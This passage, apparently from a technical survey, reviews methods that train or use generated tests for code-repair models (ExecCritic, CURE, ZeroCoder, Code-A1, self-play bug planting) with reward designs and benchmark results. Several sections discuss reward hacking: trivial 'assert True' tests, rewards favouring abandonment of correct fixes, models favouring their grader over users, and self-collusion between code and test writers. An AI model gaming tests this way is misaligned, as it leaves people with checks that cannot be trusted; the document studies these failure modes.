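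Choosing among patches gains less when the models writing them are stronger. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) took one patch per issue from each of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5, which resolved 76.8%, 75.8% and 75.8% of SWE-bench Verified. If their failures had been independent, at least one patch would have been correct for nearly 99% of the issues, but the actual figure was 84.4%. Hard issues and faulty hidden tests probably explain part of the overlap in failures, and shared misreadings may explain some of the rest. A judge based on Gemini 2.5 Flash chose patches that resolved 78.2% of the issues, only 1.4 percentage points more than Claude Opus 4.5 resolved alone.

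## Separate test writers and training on generated tests

Selection works with whatever tests a model writes. Researchers have also tried to improve the tests themselves, by having a separate agent write them and by training models to write better ones. ExecCritic (Tao et al., September 2026) combines the two approaches.

### One agent tests, another repairs

ExecCritic's test agent receives the issue and the buggy version, but no patch. It writes a test, the command to run it and a short description of the behaviour it checks. The agent has up to five attempts. A control program runs each test on the buggy version and freezes the first valid one that fails.

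A separate repair agent writes its first patch without feedback from the test. The control program then runs the frozen test on the patch. If the patch fails, the repair agent receives the output and can revise its code, up to five times. It cannot read or edit the test. If the test agent never produced a usable test, the system submits the first patch unchanged.

In django-14765, the code had to raise an error if the argument `real_apps` had the wrong type. The first patch checked the type only when the argument was non-empty, so an empty list got through. The generated test for that case failed because the code raised no error. The repair agent then changed the condition to `if real_apps is not None`, and the test passed.

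An agent that writes both the patch and the test in one session can fit the test to the patch it has just made, or weaken the test when the patch fails. ExecCritic prevents both by using a separate test writer that never sees the patch. This writer cannot copy the patch's mistakes into the test, but it can still copy mistakes from the buggy code.

Separating the two agents does not make their errors independent, because both read the same issue and often run on the same model. Freezing the test also means that a wrong test stays wrong through all five revisions. If the repair agent keeps revising until the limit instead of overruling the test, the system submits the latest patch, even if the first one was correct.

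### The same repairer with different tests

Tao and colleagues used the open-weight model Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B for both agents and varied the source of the tests. The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified before and after training the repair agent. The second column gives the share of all 500 issues for which the generated test failed on the buggy version and passed on the reference fix.

| Source of the test | Issues with a fail-to-pass test | Resolved, untrained repairer | Resolved, trained repairer |
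|---|---|---|---|
| No test (first patch) | – | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained Qwen | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Qwen | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Developers' fail-to-pass tests | – | 69.4% | 77.6% |

The untrained model's own tests lowered its resolved rate by 3.9 percentage points, or about 20 issues, while tests from GPT-5.6-sol raised it by 4.1 points. The repairer and the procedure were the same, so the difference came from the tests. Each resolved rate is an average of three repair runs, but each model wrote its tests only once, so it is unknown how much the rates would change with a second set of tests from the same model.

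The table also shows roughly how accurate tests must be to help. A straight line between the results for untrained and trained Qwen tests crosses zero when about 45% of issues have a fail-to-pass test, or 41% with the trained repairer. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* implied a similar threshold of 46%, with a different agent and model. The figures are not quite comparable, because Tao and colleagues' percentages include issues for which the test agent produced no usable test. The threshold would be higher if it covered only the tests that the repairer worked against.

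The developers' tests produced twice the gain of GPT-5.6-sol's tests. However, the developers' tests also score the final patch, so their error messages can reveal requirements missing from the issue.

### GPT-5.6 against its own tests

Using the same model to write tests and patches is not always harmful. When GPT-5.6 repaired code against tests it had written in a separate session, its resolved rate rose from 81.5% to 85.7%. The developers' tests raised it to 89.7%, so the model's own tests provided about half of that gain. GPT-5.6's tests also gave the untrained Qwen repairer about half of the gain it got from the developers' tests. If GPT-5.6 had often made the same mistakes in its tests and its patches, its tests should have helped Qwen more than they helped GPT-5.6.

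That is only weak evidence that shared misreadings were rare, because the two repairers had different issues left to fix. These experiments changed who wrote the test but did not compare separate sessions with a single session in which one agent wrote both the test and the patch, so they measure the value of better tests more directly than the value of separation.

On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6's own tests raised the resolved rate only from 61.6% to 62.3%, while the developers' tests raised it to 73.4%. Tao and colleagues suggest that coverage explains the difference. A typical SWE-Bench Pro task has three fail-to-pass tests, but some have far more, which brings the average to 14.4. A typical SWE-bench Verified task has one, and the average is 3.0. ExecCritic's test agent focuses on one behaviour per issue, so it can write a correct test and still leave most of the request unchecked.

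Faulty tasks could also widen the gap, since some SWE-Bench Pro tasks require unstated details that the repairer can find only through the developers' tests.

### How the test agent earns its reward

Tao and colleagues first trained the test agent to imitate 5,000 runs by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This raised the share of issues for which the agent wrote a fail-to-pass test from 22.2% to 39.6%. Doubling the number of examples did not raise it further.

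They then used reinforcement learning. For each training issue, the agent wrote eight tests, and the training made the higher-scoring attempts more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. The score depended on how the test behaved on the buggy version, on the reference fix and on up to eight other patches that the benchmark's hidden tests had already labelled correct or incorrect. From these patches, the system calculated the test's balanced accuracy:

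BA = ½ × (t + (1 − f))

As in the theory section, t is the share of correct patches that pass and f the share of incorrect patches that pass. The reward was then:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| No valid test | −0.2 |
| Passes on the buggy version or fails on the reference fix | 0 |
| Fail-to-pass, BA below 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Fail-to-pass, BA from 0.8 to just under 1 | 0.5 |
| Fail-to-pass, BA of 1 | 1.0 |

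Suppose there are four correct and four incorrect patches. A fail-to-pass test that accepts all eight has a BA of 0.5 and earns 0.2. If it accepts the four correct patches and only one incorrect one, its BA is 0.875 and it earns 0.5. A test that requires some detail of the reference fix might reject all the incorrect patches and two of the correct ones. Its BA would be 0.75, so it would earn only 0.2.

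A test that always passes gets no reward, because it also passes on the buggy version. A test based on a misreading of the issue usually gets no reward either, because it fails on the reference fix. The reference fix provides information that the agent cannot get from the issue or its own patches. The system also halved a positive reward if the agent used over eight more turns than the shortest attempt at the same reward level.

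After 200 steps of this training, the agent wrote a fail-to-pass test for 62.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. Its tests helped the trained repairer almost as much as GPT-5.6-sol's (4.3 points compared with 5.2), although far fewer of them were fail-to-pass. One possible reason is that the reward favours tests that also catch incorrect patches, and the fail-to-pass share does not measure this.

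Reinforcement learning needed the imitation stage first. When it started from the untrained model, the reward stayed low. That model often produced only invalid or worthless tests, and when all eight attempts at an issue earn the same reward, training has nothing to reinforce. The choice of examples to imitate also mattered. A model that had imitated GPT-5.6-sol's runs, which did not include the reasoning behind each step, improved only from 35.4% to 36.2% with reinforcement learning.

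The training data were all in Python, and the skill transferred unevenly to other languages. The agent wrote fail-to-pass tests for 66.7% of Rust issues and 58.3% of C++ issues, but for only 26.1% of C issues and 2.4% of Java issues. In C and Java, so few tests were sound that the feedback would probably do more harm than good unless the check on the buggy version removed most of the bad tests.

### How the repair agent earns its reward

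The repair agent trained separately, against one of the developers' fail-to-pass tests for each issue. It saw the test's output but not its code. Its reward depended on that test and on the full set of hidden tests:

| Final patch | Reward |
|---|---|
| Missing or invalid, or changes a test | 0 |
| Fails the chosen test | 0.1 |
| Passes the chosen test but fails the hidden tests | 0.2 |
| Passes both after revision | 1.0 |
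| Passes both at the first attempt | 1.5 |

The bonus for a correct first patch discourages the agent from submitting a careless draft and waiting for feedback. With the bonus, the first patch resolved 68.3% of issues, up from 66.4% without it, and the final patch resolved 72.6%, up from 71.4%.

Tao and colleagues also trained a repairer with generated tests in place of the developers' test. After revising its patches against the same tests from the trained test agent, it resolved 70.9% of issues, 1.7 points fewer than the repairer trained with the developers' test. A third repairer, trained on ordinary repair without test feedback, reached 70.3%. Training with generated tests therefore helped little more than training on ordinary repair, and the differences are small enough that another training run might change them.

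One possible reason is that when a generated test is wrong, the reward formula can give the agent more for abandoning a correct fix. If the test rejects a correct patch, that patch earns only 0.1, while an incorrect patch that passes the test earns 0.2. This can't happen with a developers' test, because a patch that passes all the hidden tests must also pass the chosen one. Models can also learn to seek reward more generally. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that as reinforcement learning without safety training progressed, versions of OpenAI's o3 increasingly favoured what they believed their grader wanted over what users or developers wanted.

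### What the improvement includes

Together, the two trained agents resolved 72.6% of issues, 11.4 points more than the untrained repairer without tests. Better first patches accounted for 7.1 points of that gain, and the generated tests accounted for the other 4.3.

The comparison gives the full system more computation than the baseline, as Tao and colleagues acknowledge. The baseline gets one attempt, while the full system also runs a test agent for up to 60 turns and can revise the patch. Revision took 13 extra turns on average in the runs that used it. A second attempt with the same computation, or telling the repairer only that its patch might be wrong, might have produced some of the 4.3-point gain. Extra revision is not enough by itself, since revising against the untrained model's tests lowered the resolved rate.

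ExecCritic can work on a new issue without a reference fix, but training it requires one. The test agent's reward uses the reference fix and patches labelled by hidden tests, and the repair agent's reward uses the hidden tests directly. This limits training to issues that developers have already fixed, and any faults in the hidden tests carry over into the rewards.

### Training one model to write both

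Other researchers have trained a single model to write both code and tests, mostly on short programming problems. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced one such method, CURE, in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and the system runs every program on every test. It also runs the programs on the benchmark's own tests to find out which programs are correct. CURE therefore needs tests known to be correct, but not a reference solution.

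A program earns one point for each true test it passes. The reward for a generated test depends on w, the number of incorrect programs, and k, the number of those that pass the generated test:

- If every correct program passes the test, the reward is w − k.
- If any correct program fails it, the reward is −k.

With ten correct programs and six incorrect ones, a test that accepts all the correct programs and rejects four of the incorrect ones earns 4. A test earns 0 if every program passes it or every program fails it. A test that rejects a correct program and accepts two incorrect ones earns −2.

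This reward comes from an analysis of choosing the program that passes the most tests. In the notation used for B4, θy is the chance that a test is correct, and θ1 and θ0 are the chances that an incorrect program passes a correct test and a wrong one. Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that, under independence assumptions like B4's, a correct program will outscore an incorrect one as the number of tests grows only if

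θy(1 − θ1) − (1 − θy)θ0 > 0

The first term is the chance that a test correctly catches an incorrect program, and the second is the chance that a wrong test favours that program. Correctness alone is therefore not enough, because a correct test that every program passes has θ1 = 1 and contributes nothing.

For models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, CURE raised the share of correct tests by an average of 37.8 percentage points and the share of correct programs by 5.3 points. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with CURE then wrote tests for training another model, which improved about as much as one trained on true tests. Generated tests can evidently serve as a training reward if the model writing them is good enough, though this one had learned from true tests.

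### Rewards that favour easy tests

A simpler reward would give a test one point whenever all the correct programs pass it, so a test that accepts every program would get the maximum score. When Wang, Yang and colleagues tried this reward, incorrect programs passed correct tests 42.2% of the time, compared with 36.5% under the full reward, and passed wrong tests 14.7% of the time, compared with 9.1%.

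*Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (Nunez and Najafirad, 2026) calls the drift towards such tests "permissiveness collapse". Its method, CoVer, rewards a test for how much information its passes and failures give about the number of true tests each program passes. A test gets no reward if every program passes it, because it then gives no information, or if worse programs are more likely to pass it.

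With the simpler reward, the average score of CoVer's 7-billion-parameter model on five benchmarks fell from 35.9% to 33.9%. Training the model only to write programs gave 33.5%, so learning to write tests under the simpler reward brought almost no benefit. CoVer also depends on true tests, and Nunez and Najafirad warn that a version without them would have to deal with "coordinated hallucinations" between the two roles.

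### When agreement is the reward

Without true tests, the obvious reward is agreement: the program and the test each earn a point when the program passes. The earlier example with two readings of an issue shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the model now follows the wrong reading with probability q when writing either a program or a test, and a program again passes only if the test follows the same reading.

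A test or program based on the correct reading then earns an average reward of 1 − q, and one based on the wrong reading earns q. Training reinforces whichever reading earns more, so it removes the misreading if q is below one half and removes the correct reading if q is above it. Programs initially pass 68% of the time when q is 20%, and 52% of the time when q is 60%. The pass rate can climb to 100% in both cases, but in the second the model ends up misreading the problem every time. A test that accepts any program would earn even more at the start.

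Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroCoder*, tried training of this kind without any true tests. Their model wrote eight programs and eight tests per problem, and a selection rule such as CodeT or B4 picked out a group of programs that appeared correct. Each program in the group earned 1. The system scored each test against one program from the group:

reward = agreement + λ × (share of altered programs that fail the test) + format

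Agreement is 1 if the chosen program passes the test and 0 otherwise. The altered programs are copies of the chosen program with small faults added. Format is −1 if the test cannot run and 0 otherwise. λ rises from 1 to 1.5 during training. The statement `assert True` gets the full point for agreement but rejects none of the altered programs.

For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the average score on programming problems rose from 34.7% to between 35.1% and 39.8%, depending on the selection rule. A version that also used ten problems with true tests, both to adjust B4's settings and to provide some of the rewards, reached 42.2%. Without the reward for rejecting altered programs, that version scored 35.3%, just 0.6 points above the untrained model. This is the clearest evidence that joint training for agreement gains little when easy tests aren't penalized.

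The evidence that agreement reinforces wrong answers is less direct. Fan and colleagues found that the share of incorrect programs in the selected group fluctuated and sometimes rose during training. They attribute this to fixed selection rules that no longer suit the model as it changes. The programs in these experiments still improved overall during the 150 training steps.

Before training, the researchers removed problems where the programs and tests gave too little variety in results, including any where every program passed every test. This may have removed some of the worst cases, where the model always misread the problem in the same way, but not problems that it misread most of the time. The altered programs do not help with such a misreading either, because if the chosen program is wrong, the test that checks for its wrong behaviour most precisely gets the highest reward. To measure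 the effect directly, researchers would have to take problems with a known misreading and count how often the model followed it before and after training.

Fan and colleagues also trained models only to write programs, using the untrained model's tests as the reward. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score fell from 34.7% to 31.1% when the tests stayed the same, and to 32.9% when the model wrote new ones during training. The other two models also scored slightly lower with either method. A program received a reward only if it passed every generated test, so both wrong tests and weak ones could have misdirected the training.

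*CoSPlay* (2026) uses agreement to improve programs and tests while working on a problem, without training the model. It replaces tests that only a few programs pass, because such a test may be tied to one particular mistake. It is more cautious about replacing a test that every program fails, because the test may have exposed a bug they all share. But when most programs share a misreading, only a few may pass a correct test, and this rule would then replace it.

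### A tester that earns more when code fails

Giving the program writer and the test writer opposing rewards removes their incentive to agree. In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) train one model to write programs that pass tests and another to write tests that programs fail. They argue that a single model in both roles could collude with itself if it saw the program while writing the test, since an easy test would help the program earn rewards. They did not test this claim, as the model in their single-model comparison saw only the problem description when writing tests.

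The opposite danger is a tester that earns its reward with impossible tests. To prevent this, Wang, Yan and colleagues check each test against a reference solution and correct the expected output if it is wrong. The tester's reward also combines validity with difficulty:

reward = α × validity + (1 − α) × difficulty

Validity is the share of tests that have correct expected outputs and meet other basic requirements. Difficulty rises as programs fail more of the new tests, relative to their results on tests that earlier programs failed. When the reward counted only validity (α = 1), the tester converged on trivial tests. When it counted only difficulty (α = 0), training became unstable. A combined measure of the tests' accuracy and ability to detect faults then rose from 3.6 before training to only 3.9, compared with 7.1 when the two were weighted equally.

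At the smallest model size, 1.5 billion parameters, average programming scores were 57.0% with separate models given opposing rewards, 55.9% with one model in both roles and 56.2% with human-written tests. At 7 billion parameters, using separate models made little difference, with all three methods scoring between 70.4% and 70.7%.

In Code-A1, the tester benefited from seeing the program, and hiding it lowered the smallest model's average from 57.0% to 55.0%. Code-A1 corrects any wrong outputs that the tester copies from faulty code, so the tester can use the program to find inputs that expose bugs without passing on the program's mistakes.

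### Self-play with planted bugs

In repository repair, a model can create its own training tasks by breaking working code and using the original version as the reference fix. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) train one model both to plant bugs and to repair them.

The model receives a repository without an issue and must work out how to run its tests. It plants a bug that makes some tests fail, then removes or weakens tests to hide the bug. The same model then acts as the repairer and sees the test changes in reverse, which specify what the code should do. The system restores the original test files before scoring a patch, so the repairer cannot pass by editing them. The system also checks that every file changed to plant the bug contributes to the failure.

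The reward for planting a valid bug depends on s, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

- If 0 < s < 1, the reward is 1 − 1.8s.
- If s is 0 or 1, the reward is −0.8.

An invalid bug earns −1. If one in eight attempts to fix a bug succeeds, the bug earns about 0.78, and if half succeed, it earns 0.1. This scoring encourages bugs that are hard but possible to fix. A bug that every attempt fixes is penalized, so the two roles cannot both do well just by keeping the tasks easy.

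The method raised the resolved rate by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it outperformed a comparison model that learned from human-written issues and tests. But the repairer always receives tests whose expected results fit the original code, so it never has to work out the intended behaviour from an issue. The training improves its ability to repair code when that behaviour is known, but gives it no direct practice in writing tests without that knowledge.

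A model also learns little from self-play when it cannot solve any of its own tasks. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a stronger teacher model that attempts the same tasks. If all the student's attempts fail and the teacher reliably succeeds, the student learns from the teacher's verified repairs before returning to reinforcement learning. The reported gains over self-play by the student alone were 2.6 and 4.1 percentage points. Adding a teacher to self-play accounted for less than half of each gain. The other 1.8 and 2.5 points came from choosing tasks by comparing the student's results with the teacher's, with roughly the same computing budget.
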